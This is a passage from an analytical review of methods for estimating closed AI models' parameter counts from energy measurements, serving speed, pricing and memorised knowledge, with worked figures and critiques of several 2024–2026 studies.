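Suppose the 30-billion-parameter model from the earlier example runs at 16 bits, with a 1-billion-parameter model drafting five tokens at a time for it. If each drafted token has an 80% chance of acceptance, each pass of the large model yields an average of 3.4 tokens. That pass takes 12.5 milliseconds and the five passes of the small model take 2.1, so the pair produces about 230 tokens per second, compared with a limit of 80 for the large model alone. An observer who did not know about the drafting would infer that the model had about 10 billion parameters.

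The speed also varies with the text, because some text is easier to draft. Erdil found acceptance rates from 70% to 90% for pairs of Llama models, depending on the pair and the prompt. In the example, those rates would give speeds of 190 to 280 tokens per second and inferred sizes of 12.6 to 8.5 billion parameters. If the operator also stored both models at 4 bits, the estimate at 80% acceptance would fall to 2.6 billion, less than a tenth of the true size. The published speed of a closed model can reflect any undisclosed mixture of these techniques.

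### Sensor error and sampling

Most studies rely on the GPU's built-in power sensor. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, examined this sensor on more than 70 Nvidia GPUs and checked some of them against an external meter. Nvidia's documentation gave the accuracy as ±5 W, but the actual error was about ±5% of the power draw, or ±35 W for a chip drawing 700 W. The error varied between cards, even of the same model. On any single card, however, the readings rose almost perfectly in line with the true power. Two AI models tested on the same card are therefore comparable, but a difference of a few percent between tests on separate cards may come from the sensors.

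Timing can cause larger errors. On the A100 and H100, the sensor updates every 100 milliseconds but averages the power over only 25 of them, so it misses three-quarters of the run. Yang and colleagues tested an A100 with a load that alternated between high and low power. For some patterns, the energy readings had random errors with a standard deviation of up to 30%. Adding short pauses between repetitions, so that the sensor sampled different parts of the load, reduced this to below 5%.

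That load was a deliberate worst case. The missed intervals matter most for short prompts and brief tests, and less when a model writes a long answer, because it should then draw fairly steady power. Checking the sensor more often than it updates does not help. Saad-Falcon and colleagues checked every 50 milliseconds, which on an A100 would read each value twice. They estimate that their software readings could be off by 10–15%.

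The driver, the software that connects the GPU to the operating system, can also affect the result. On an RTX 3090, the default power reading covers the past second under most recent drivers but only the past 100 milliseconds under version 530. A one-second average taken at the start of a test includes power from before the test began. *PowerSensor3* (2025), a paper on an open-source power meter, notes that some researchers have made their GPU programs run several orders of magnitude longer to collect enough samples. Yang and Armour instead discarded the first 10% and last 15% of each benchmark run. Their repeated runs still differed by a median of 7%.

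These errors are large enough to obscure the difference between two similar models, but they are much smaller than the fourfold error from a wrong guess about the number format or the tenfold effect of batching.

### The chip or the whole facility

A meter can cover the chip alone, the whole computer or the entire data centre. Elsworth and colleagues measured all the energy Google uses to serve Gemini prompts, except for networks and users' devices. AI chips accounted for 58% of it, the host computers' processors and memory for 25%, idle reserve machines for 10%, and cooling and other overhead for 8%. Total energy was about 1.7 times what the chips used.

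The median text prompt took 0.24 Wh with everything included. A narrower method, similar to those of earlier studies, gave 0.10 Wh for the same prompt. This 2.4-fold gap is wider than 1.7-fold, so the narrower method must also give a lower figure for the chips themselves. Elsworth and colleagues list two differences that could explain this. Their full method measures power at the power supply instead of the chip, and it uses the chips' actual workload in production.

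Energy left out of a measurement can change how machines rank, because the amount varies from one design to another. It does not change how models rank if including it multiplies every reading by a fixed factor such as 1.7. Yang and Armour found that the GB10 used 0.61 times the energy of the RTX PRO 6000 when they counted only the GB10's graphics processor. When they included the rest of its chip package, which contains the memory, the ratio was 1.03. The reading for the RTX PRO 6000 already included its memory, so the narrower comparison favored the GB10. Saad-Falcon and colleagues counted only the graphics part of Apple's chips, which probably gives the M4 Max a similar advantage over Nvidia's cards.

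The widest measurement boundary is right for estimating environmental impact, but a narrow one is better for estimating a model's size, because cooling and reserve machines depend on the operator, not the model. Google's figure also includes the smaller models that sort prompts and rank answers, so it does not describe any single model.

### What existing standards hold fixed

Three projects have tried to standardise such measurements. MLPerf Power, an industry benchmark, compares computer systems, while AI Energy Score and ML.ENERGY compare models. The table is based on descriptions by Yang and Armour and by Elsworth and colleagues.

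| Standard | What it holds fixed | What it lets vary | What it meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPerf Power | A minimum accuracy for each task | The hardware, from tiny devices to large data-centre systems | The system |
| AI Energy Score | H100 chips, batch size 1, the tasks | Answer length | Mainly the GPU |
| ML.ENERGY | A steady, realistic load | Batch size, A100 or H100 chips | The GPU |

AI Energy Score is the most suitable for estimating model size, because it fixes both the chip and the batch size. Its developers suggest adding 30% to the GPU figure for the host computer and multiplying by 1.2 for the data centre. Together these adjustments multiply the GPU figure by 1.56, close to Google's factor of 1.7. But AI Energy Score runs one request at a time, which few commercial services do, so its results overstate the energy an answer takes in practice. ML.ENERGY gives more realistic figures,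 but its batch size can differ between models. Elsworth and colleagues report that two earlier methods differed sixfold for Llama 3.1 70B, giving about 580 and 3,600 prompts per kilowatt-hour.

MLPerf Power requires a minimum accuracy, which prevents testers from quantising a model until it uses very little energy but answers badly. None of the three was designed to reveal a model's size or training compute.

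Two measurements made on different chips or with different boundaries are still roughly comparable if someone has run a few of the same models under both sets of conditions. The number format, batch size and text lengths have to match, or the comparison may put the models in the wrong order. A measurement that others can use should therefore state:

- the type and number of chips, their power limit, and whether all the weights fit in their memory
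- the size of the stored weights in bytes, and the formats the chip uses for the weights, the cache and the arithmetic
- the batch size, or the load if the batch size varies
- the prompt and answer lengths, including any limit on the answer and whether reasoning was on
- the serving software and its version, and whether it used speculative decoding
- the sensor, driver version, sampling interval and number of repetitions
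- which parts of the computer or data centre the energy figure covers
- the test scores that the model reached under exactly these conditions

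## Inferring the size of closed models from speed and price

Someone who uses a closed model over the internet can see how fast it answers and how much it costs, but cannot meter its chips and usually doesn't know the number format or the batch size. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of open-weight models that companies host for paying customers, defines the two usual timing measures. The time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token of the answer. Output speed is the number of tokens per second after that. Prices are usually in dollars per million tokens, with a lower rate for the prompt than for the answer.

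| What a customer sees | What affects it besides the model's size |
|---|---|
| Time to first token | Prompt length, queues, network delay, chips |
| Output speed | Chips, batch size, number format, speculative decoding, text length |
| Price | Chip costs, batch size, profit margin, competitors' prices |

To estimate a model's size, an outsider has to assume values for the right-hand column and work out which size would produce the observed speed and price. This requires a theory of how size, speed and cost are related, such as the one in Erdil's 2025 paper on inference economics.

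### Why speed costs money

On a single chip there is little to trade off. Since a batch shares each reading of the weights, adding a request costs nothing as long as the arithmetic takes less time than the reading. On an H100 with 16-bit weights, the two times are equal at a batch size of about 300:

Balanced batch size = (bytes per weight × FLOP/s) ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

(2 × 1e15) ÷ (2 × 3.3e12) = 303

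At the optimal batch size, shrinking the batch would raise the cost per token without speeding up generation, and enlarging it would slow generation without lowering the cost. The formula for this batch size does not include the model's size.

An operator who wants more speed has to split the model across several chips, so that each reads only part of the weights. The chips must then combine their partial results after every large matrix multiplication, and a standard layer has four of these in sequence. In the simple version of Erdil's theory, each exchange takes longer as the number of chips grows:

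Time per token = layers × 4 × 2 µs × (√chips − 1) + weights in bytes ÷ (chips × memory bandwidth)

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 140 GB of 16-bit weights. On 26 H100s, exchanging results between chips takes 2.6 milliseconds per token and reading the weights takes 1.6, which gives the maximum speed of about 234 tokens per second. By the same formula, 8 chips would give about 155 tokens per second, and 100 chips only about 162, because they would spend most of their time exchanging results.

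In this simple version, running a model at its top speed costs only about three times as much per token as running it as cheaply as possible. The real range is much wider because the connections between chips have limited bandwidth. Each request in a batch adds to the data the chips exchange, so higher speed requires smaller batches, which leave fewer customers to share the cost of the chips. Each model therefore has a curve along which the cost per token rises with speed. A customer sees one point near that curve, at a price that includes the operator's profit.

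The theory also gives a rule of thumb that if larger dense models add layers at the usual rate, their top speed is inversely proportional to the square root of their parameter count. Google's fastest times for its PaLM models fit this well. The versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token, and scaling up from the smallest predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the larger two.

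Outsiders have to work backwards from speed to size, which makes errors larger. If speed falls with the square root of size, a model that runs twice as fast should be a quarter of the size, so a hidden technique that doubles a model's speed makes it look a quarter of its actual size.

### How well the theory matched real providers

The full version of the theory also accounts for attention, mixture-of-experts designs and realistic limits on how much of a chip's peak performance an operator can use. To predict which point on each curve a provider would choose, Erdil assumes that customers pick the service with the highest speed^α ÷ price, where a larger α means that they care more about speed. An α of about 3 fitted market data, but the figures below are based on an α of 4, H100s at $2 an hour, speculative decoding, and 8-bit weights for every model except GPT-4, for which they use 16-bit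 weights. GPT-4's parameter count comes from second-hand reports.

| Model | Total parameters | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 107 | $0.27 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 116 | $1.10 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 61 | $1.31 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion | 61 | $4.53 | 100 |

Speed alone is a poor guide to total size here. DeepSeek-V3 has almost ten times as many parameters as Llama 3 70B but is slightly faster, and GPT-4 runs at the same speed as a Llama model less than a quarter of its size. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 are mixtures of experts, while the two Llama models are dense. Cost differs within each pair, but it does not rise with active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 costs four times as much per token as Llama 3 70B, with about half as many active parameters.

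Erdil compared the theory with 2024 data from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI services. The fastest provider using Nvidia chips served Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second for $0.20 per million tokens, and Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second for $0.90 per million. Erdil judged that both speeds were within about a factor of 2 of the theory's limits, and that the provider charged less than twice the rental cost of its chips.

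The full theory initially failed for Llama 3 70B because the leading provider offered a better combination of speed and price than the theory allowed, even with 8-bit weights. Erdil concluded that the provider must be using speculative decoding or a similar technique, which can roughly halve the time per token and would bring the figures back within the theory's limits.

That conclusion is reasonable for a model of known size, but for a closed model, the same surprise could equally mean that the model is smaller than expected.

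The size estimate also depends on the type of chip. Groq runs models on its own chips, which read memory at up to 80 TB per second, compared with 3.3 for Nvidia's H100. Its service was two to three times as fast as the fastest one on Nvidia hardware. By the square-root rule, an outsider who assumed Nvidia chips would underestimate the size of a model on Groq's by a factor of 4 to 9. Erdil found that each generation of Nvidia chips raised speed by about 25% at a given cost, so mistaking one generation for the next would change the inferred size by a factor of only about 1.6.

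Chips' inference performance is also improving faster than their FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, accounting for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. Updating only the arithmetic speed in a theory calibrated on last year's chips is therefore not enough.

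### The estimate for GPT-4o

In December 2024, before publishing the paper, Erdil used an internal Epoch AI version of this theory to estimate the size of GPT-4o. The aim was to show that leading models had shrunk. OpenAI's models had grown from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to a reported 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, and on that trend the largest models of late 2024 would have had close to 10 trillion. But developers were serving their newer models faster and more cheaply:

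| Model | Output tokens per second | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not given | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | up to 55 | $30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 100–150 | $10 |

Erdil assumed that OpenAI used Nvidia H200s and could otherwise have earned $3 an hour from each. Erdil then drew the curve of speed against cost for GPT-4 and for several scaled-down copies of it. GPT-4o had to be small enough to run comfortably at over 100 tokens per second and still make OpenAI a profit at $10 per million tokens. A copy about an eighth the size of GPT-4 fitted best. An eighth of 1.8 trillion parameters is 225 billion, which Erdil rounded to about 200 billion. Erdil said the estimate "could easily be off by a factor of 2", which gives a range of roughly 100 to 400 billion.

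The price helps in estimating the model's size only when combined with the speed, because high speed forces an operator to leave most of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. At $3 an hour, $10 pays for 12,000 seconds on one chip, so OpenAI would break even on a million tokens if each chip generated 83 tokens per second across all its users. If the chips did nothing but arithmetic at 70% of their peak speed, they could reach that rate with a model of 4.2 trillion active parameters, more than twice GPT-4's reported total.

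Size estimates also depend on the assumed profit, as the one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows. Erdil thought that a very well-optimised service might just break even running a model as large as the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed of 60 tokens per second and price of $15 per million tokens. The estimate of around 400 billion parameters rests mainly on the assumption that Anthropic charged well above its costs. Erdil also considered that the model slowed little on texts of 100,000 tokens.

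The factor of 2 is probably too narrow for total parameters. A scaled-down GPT-4 keeps the original's ratio of total to active parameters, but GPT-4o may have a different one. DeepSeek-V3, which came out two weeks after the article, has 671 billion parameters. Erdil's later paper gives it a speed of 116 tokens per second at a cost of $1.10 per million tokens. That speed is within GPT-4o's range, and GPT-4o's price is about nine times that cost. GPT-4o's speed and price are therefore also compatible with a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, more than three times the estimate. Even an exact parameter count would not give GPT-4o's training compute.

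The broader claim, that leading models had become smaller, has better support because it does not depend on the theory. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3 70B both outperformed the original GPT-4 on Artificial Analysis's combined test scores, and anyone can verify their parameter counts.

Erdil did not expect the shrinking to continue. Erdil put an 80% chance on most next-generation models, due in the first half of 2025, having more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance on the largest models growing less than tenfold in the three years after that. The first forecast is hard to score because the leading developers withhold parameter counts, and the second runs until about 2028. Disclosures about later models would be weak evidence of GPT-4o's size, since a successor can be several times larger or smaller. Testing the GPT-4o estimate directly would require a parameter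 count from OpenAI.

### Does price follow size?

There is a good argument that price should reflect a model's size, at least for open-weight models. In a forum post, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues call the number of active parameters the most important factor in the cost of serving a model. Any company can host an open-weight model, so competition should push the lowest price close to the cost of running it. They therefore use the cheapest provider's price as a measure of cost.

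The argument is weaker for closed models because only the developer and its partners can sell access. It also assumes that cost per parameter stays roughly constant, but Gundlach and colleagues point out that techniques such as speculative decoding keep lowering it.

Li and colleagues compared parameter counts with the listed prices of selected large open-weight models in late 2025. Price did not simply rise with total parameters, and models with similar numbers of active parameters had different prices. The study shows this in a chart but does not report a correlation coefficient, so active parameters may still explain a good part of the price. But the link between price and cost should be stronger for these open-weight models than for closed ones.

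One reason for the weak link is that providers copy one another's prices. For popular models, most listed prices were within 5% of the developer's own, although speeds varied widely between providers. If companies with different chips and software all charge the same, the price cannot reflect what each spends. Sending about 1.5 million requests for Qwen3-32B to selected providers still cost 38% less than the official price. Several of the researchers work for the company behind AI Ping, which routed the requests, so they have an interest in showing that providers differ.

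Prices also tend to change little after a model's release. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compiled about 21,000 listed prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers and found that the price of a given model fell by only about 10% a year. The cost of running it presumably fell faster as chips and software improved. The original GPT-4 still cost $60 per million output tokens in December 2024, 21 months after its release. Part of the sixfold price difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may therefore reflect their ages rather than their sizes.

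### Falling prices for the same capability

Price is an even less stable guide to capability, because the price of reaching a given test score has been falling quickly. Estimates of the rate vary with the method. An early analysis by Epoch AI found that the price per token of models reaching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, depending on the score.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Price of Progress* that price per token makes progress look too fast, because newer models write more tokens per question. They multiplied each model's token use on a test by the lowest available price per token, and estimated how this cost changed over time for models with equal scores. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, and 12-fold on AIME-style mathematics.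 For SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, they had so few models that the data are consistent with no decline.

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that across five tests, the lowest price of reaching a given score has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, illustrate this with GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

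| Estimate | What it follows | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, early analysis | Price per token for a given score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a test, for a given score | 5- to 12-fold |
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a given score | 13-fold |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | Listed price per token for a given capability | 2.1-fold |
| Zhu, not adjusted | Listed price of the same model | 1.1-fold |

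Zhu's adjusted figure is probably so much lower than Roodman's because it covers the whole market, while Roodman tracks only the cheapest option at each moment. Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models used more tokens, which cancelled out the lower price per token.

A price therefore indicates little about capability unless its date is known. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and scored 86% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 88% at $0.18 in February 2025. Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the company's earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. At Roodman's average rate, a drop of that size takes about nine months.

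Size explains only part of these declines. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes by looking only at open-weight models, whose profit margins should be small, and dividing out the improvement in chip prices. This left a decline of about 3-fold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms in a broad sense, including better training data, distillation and smaller models. The ratio between their figures for all models and for open-weight ones suggests that competition contributed a further factor of 1.2 on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on AIME. If closed developers' margins can shrink that fast, an outsider cannot assume the same margins from one year to the next.

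The cost of running the highest-scoring model available rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute this to larger models and longer reasoning. The increase is consistent with Erdil's forecast that models would grow again, but does not confirm it, because longer reasoning raises the cost of an answer even when the model stays the same size.

Once the date is known, cost helps predict capability. In Gundlach and colleagues' data on GPQA Diamond, the date alone explained 29% of the variation in scores, while the date and the cost of running the test together explained 74%. Adding cost raised the figure from 34% to 75% for AIME, and from 13% to 27% for SWE-bench Verified. But calculating this cost requires the number of tokens each model used on the test, and anyone who runs the test to find that number also gets the score.

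The listed price per token is available without running the model, but it is less reliable than speed. In early 2024, Mistral Large cost 12 times as much per token as Claude 3 Haiku, which came out a week later. Mistral Large scored only three points higher on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's data.

### Timing tests on models of known size

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly checks timing-based size estimates against the public sizes of 32 open-weight models, which range from 135 million to 30 billion parameters.

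For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimated parameter count was wrong by about 53% on average. With an error of that size, an 8-billion-parameter model could be estimated at about 4 or 12 billion. Some errors were much smaller, such as 14% for Qwen2.5-7B and 18% for OLMo-3-7B. For models below 3 billion parameters, the error was often above 100%. The 53% average is for cases where the model's width is already known. Estimating the width too raised the average error for larger models to about 65%.

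An average error of 53% is similar to the factor of 2 that Erdil gave for GPT-4o, and would be small enough to distinguish models that differ several-fold in size. However, the largest model tested had less than a sixth of the parameters that Erdil estimated for GPT-4o. Ellis and colleagues also ran the models themselves, with software whose behaviour they had calibrated, and write that they have not tested the timing estimates on mixture-of-experts deployments or in varied serving environments. Even in the laboratory, the Qwen3.5 models had a different relation between timing and design from the others, so an outsider may need to know a model's family before estimating its size.

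### Why commercial services are harder

The speed a customer measures on a commercial service depends on how much other customers are using it. In Li and colleagues' data, requests were fewest between 6 and 8 in the morning, Beijing time, and peaked in the middle of the afternoon. Batch sizes and queues change with demand, and the time to first token includes any wait. Some providers gave slow responses to fewer than 0.3% of requests, and others to nearly 5%.

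A service's speed can also change in the weeks after a model comes out. For several models, Li and colleagues measured a shorter time to first token in their last week of measurements than in the first week after the provider listed the model, probably because providers had improved their systems. A size estimate based on the first week could therefore be larger than one based on the last, even though the model had not changed.

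Differences between providers can be larger still. By sending each request to a fast provider, AI Ping raised the average output speed of DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 90% over the official service. The square-root rule strictly applies only to dense models, but as a rough guide, a 90% difference in speed would correspond to a 3.6-fold difference in size.

Two requests to the same product may reach different weights. Li and colleagues note that a provider may quantise or fine-tune a model, or send some requests to a related variant. Their study covers open-weight models, and customers have even less chance of noticing such changes in a closed model, because they cannot inspect its weights.

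Comparing two models from the same company on the same day removes some of these problems, since the company is more likely to run both on similar chips and at similar margins. The comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-4 Turbo did this, and a two- to threefold difference in speed with a threefold difference in price is reasonable evidence that the faster, cheaper model is smaller. Measuring at quiet hours over several weeks would also reduce the effect of other customers' demand. But repetition cannot correct for number format, chip type or speculative decoding, because these can shift every reading in the same direction.

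## Inferring size from what a model has memorised

Size estimates based on speed and price depend on the operator's chips and business decisions, but what a model has memorised depends mostly on its weights, which give nearly the same answers on any hardware. In 2026 two researchers separately tried to estimate the size of closed models from what the models had memorised. One asked about obscure facts, and the other tested word-for-word recall of famous texts.

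### Why facts take up parameters

A model can work out the answer to a sum it has never seen, but not the year in which a small town was founded. It either has the year stored in its weights or has to guess. If general knowledge narrows the year down to about 500 possibilities, storing the exact one takes about 9 bits, because 2⁹ = 512. A model that knows a billion unrelated facts of this kind has to store about 9 billion bits. If a parameter can hold at most 2 bits, the model must have at least 4.5 billion parameters:

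Total parameters ≥ bits of memorised facts ÷ maximum bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information a parameter can hold by training models on invented biographies. Details such as birth dates and employers were chosen at random, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured about 3.6 bits per parameter using random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Raising the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits increased the capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

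The usual estimate is therefore 2 to 4 bits per parameter, but the figure depends on the experimental set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits in an experiment with random labels. The exact figure is not very important here, because nobody can list everything a model knows and add up the bits. Researchers instead measure recall in open-weight models of known size, fit a curve, and use it to estimate the size of closed models from their recall. The storage argument only explains why such a curve should exist.

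Recall can show a model's minimum size but not its maximum, because a model that recalls little may have plenty of unused capacity or have filled it with something else. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of junk text with one part of useful text, the models' capacity for useful facts fell 20-fold, even though each useful fact still appeared 100 times.

The minimum applies to total parameters, because a mixture-of-experts model can store facts in any of its experts. In the same experiments, dense models stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter as models with 32 experts, which used just 8.8% of their parameters for each token. But training compute depends on active parameters. In the large mixture-of-experts models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and the K2-Horizon team, the total is 16 to 33 times the active count, so even an exact total would leave the active count uncertain.

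The number of training tokens is also unknown. Recall depends on it, unlike running cost, because a model stores more facts when it is trained on them more often. But an outsider cannot tell whether a high recall score comes from a larger model or a longer training run.

Recall also depends somewhat on how an operator runs the model. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding the weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it from 2 bits of knowledge per parameter to 0.7.

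### A test of obscure facts

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The first tier includes a question about the capital of Norway, and the last includes one about which river the Bolshaya Khopa flows into. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions. It could not write the hard ones, because a model can only write questions about facts it has memorised, so Li drew those from the database Wikidata and from publication records. Many of the hard questions ask for a computer scientist's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with that person.

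Six reference models, from Qwen 2.5 0.5B to Gemini 3.1 Pro, determined the tiers. If one of them answered a question correctly and the next smaller one did not, the question went into the larger model's tier. The seventh tier holds questions that none of the six could answer. Because Gemini 3.1 Pro's own correct answers defined the sixth tier, it gets an artificially high score there, and Li's main results leave it out.

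Li first published the study in April 2026 and later revised it. In the revised version, a model's accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly, averaged over the tiers. A line fitted to 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters gives:

Accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(N) + 0.242

Here N is the total number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, so:

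log₁₀(N) = (0.826 − 0.242) ÷ 0.159 = 3.67

N ≈ 4,700 billion, or 4.7 trillion

The line explains 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.91). When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of the predictions were within a factor of 3 of the actual size. The 90% prediction interval extends a factor of 3.2 in either direction, which gives a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5.

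Total parameters also predicted recall better than active parameters among the 41 mixture-of-experts models, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. This agrees with the storage experiments, though part of the gap is probably because the models' active parameter counts vary too little to show much of a trend.

### No clear improvement at a given size

Newer models need far fewer parameters to reach a given score on reasoning tests. If the same were true of factual recall, a curve fitted to older models would overestimate the size of newer ones.

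Li checked this on 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so the data are consistent with no improvement. Accuracy would have risen by 1.29 points a month if the parameters needed for a given level of recall had halved every three and a half months, the rate one proposed law gives for capability in general.

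The interval is still consistent with some progress. At its upper end, a model could match the recall of a model 1.8 times its size from a year earlier, compared with nearly 11 times its size under the proposed law.

SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, shows a similarly flat trend, but Li had scores for only ten models of known size. The flat trend means recall could pass the transfer test over time, which prices and reasoning scores fail.

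### How a scoring rule changed the estimates

The first version of the study estimated that GPT-5.5 had about 9.7 trillion parameters. In May 2026, two independent researchers re-analysed the data and found that the code did not match the scoring method described in the paper. The scoring at the time deducted a point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed badly on obscure questions could get a negative score for a tier. According to the paper, those negative scores counted, but the code replaced them with zero.

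This raised small models' scores most. If a small model gets 5% of a tier right and 80% wrong, and declines to answer the rest, its score should be −75%, but the code recorded 0. Raising small models' scores flattens the fitted line, so a high score corresponds to a much larger model.

The researchers also flagged 131 of the questions (9.4%) as ambiguous or wrong. Most concerned scientists who shared a name with another scientist. One was about the highest peak in Bangladesh, and newer surveys had changed the answer.

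Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. The researchers did not consider this figure reliable either. They took the change as evidence that the method depends too much on scoring details. The time trend remained even when they controlled for developer and model family, and they thought the basic idea was sound.

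The author accepted the criticism and said that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, with no outside review. The reply included estimates for twelve combinations of settings, and this table shows seven of them. The estimates are for GPT-5.5 without extra reasoning, so the original setting gives 8.8 trillion instead of 9.7 trillion.

| Score for a wrong answer | Negative tier scores | Models used for the fit | R² | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
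|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cannot occur | All open-weight | 0.908 | 7.6 trillion | 1.7 trillion |
| −0.5 | Set to zero | All open-weight | 0.920 | 8.3 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| −0.5 | Kept | All open-weight | 0.878 | 3.1 trillion | 1.8 trillion |
| −1 (original) | Set to zero | All open-weight | 0.917 | 8.8 trillion | 3.6 trillion |
| −1 | Kept | All open-weight | 0.784 | 1.9 trillion | 1.9 trillion |
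| 0 | Cannot occur | Mixture-of-experts only | 0.673 | 10.4 trillion | 2.0 trillion |
| −1 | Kept | Mixture-of-experts only | 0.802 | 2.6 trillion | 2.5 trillion |

Given this spread, the author conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

The revised version removes the penalty for wrong answers, so tier scores can no longer be negative. It also drops 89 questions and reports intervals instead of single figures. It uses the same scoring rule as the first row of the table, but estimates GPT-5.5's size at 4.7 trillion parameters instead of 7.6 trillion. Li reports that dropping the questions changed the leading models' estimates by less than 5%, so other changes, such as the choice of models for the fit, must account for most of the difference.

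### Why a good fit was not enough

Setting negative scores to zero is defensible because it predicted the sizes of known models better, but the fit to those models barely constrains the estimates for the largest closed ones. In Li's revised analysis, scoring wrong answers at 0 gives an R² of 0.910 and an estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. Scoring them at −0.5 and keeping negative tier scores gives an R² of 0.905 and an estimate of 2.2 trillion.

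An R² of 0.91 is also less impressive than it sounds, because the largest model in the fit has about 12,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. Over such a range, a line can explain most of the variation and still be off by a factor of 3 for individual models. The size estimate is also sensitive to accuracy. A difference of one percentage point changes it by 16%, and five points double it.

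GPT-5.5 also scored above the range of the calibration data, in which the best open-weight model scored 77.3%. Li had only two calibration points above 1 trillion parameters, so the data could hardly show whether the relationship between score and size changes for the largest models.

Finally, closed models may behave differently from the models in the fit. GPT-4.1 guesses when it can't recall an answer, while Claude Opus 4.7 often declines to reply. With no penalty for wrong answers, the estimates are 2.2 trillion parameters for GPT-4.1 and 538 billion for Opus 4.7. With a one-point penalty, both are 1.2 trillion. Li left some open-weight models out of the fit because they refused too often or later training had damaged their recall. An outsider may not know whether a closed model should be left out for the same reasons.

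### Recall of famous texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tests a model by giving it a fragment of a famous text, such as *Hamlet*, the Bible or the US Constitution, and asking for the next word. The test uses no factual questions or judge models. Nearly every developer's training data should include such texts many times, so differences in recall should mostly reflect model size.

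Nikolić used 37 texts, with 100 fragments at each of six lengths from 4 to 24 words. Each fragment went to the model in five differently worded prompts, and an answer counted as correct if any of the five produced the right word. Nikolić also measured how far each model's accuracy exceeded its accuracy on four obscure recent texts. This gave 444 numbers per model, and a standard statistical method (principal component analysis) found the weighted combination of them that best separated the models. A curve then converts this combined score, z, into parameters in billions:

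N = 41.2 × e^(0.62z)

On 19 dense open-weight models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, the curve had an R² of 0.95. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every prediction was within a factor of 2.

A second test compares two models directly by measuring, for each text, which one predicted more words correctly and by how much. If neither model were better overall, each text would be equally likely to favour either one, so the test checks whether the observed lead is too large to be chance. When the test identified one dense model as larger than another, the result was correct about 90% of the time.

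The order of difficulty of the famous texts was also similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.43 for the obscure texts. This supports the assumption that the models were trained on the famous texts in similar proportions.

For mixture-of-experts models, Nikolić claims only a lower bound on size. The bound is either half the size that the curve gives or the size of the largest dense model that the target clearly beat, whichever is larger. On 16 open-weight models, the bounds were between 11% and 86% of the stated size, and Nikolić counts all of them as valid.

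One of these lower bounds, 151 billion parameters for WizardLM-2 8x22B, is probably slightly too high. The model's stated size is 176 billion parameters, which is 8 times 22. But it is a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, which has 141 billion parameters because its experts share some of their layers. One failure in 16 is still a good record, but it shows that halving the estimate does not guarantee a valid lower bound.

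### What the two methods give for closed models

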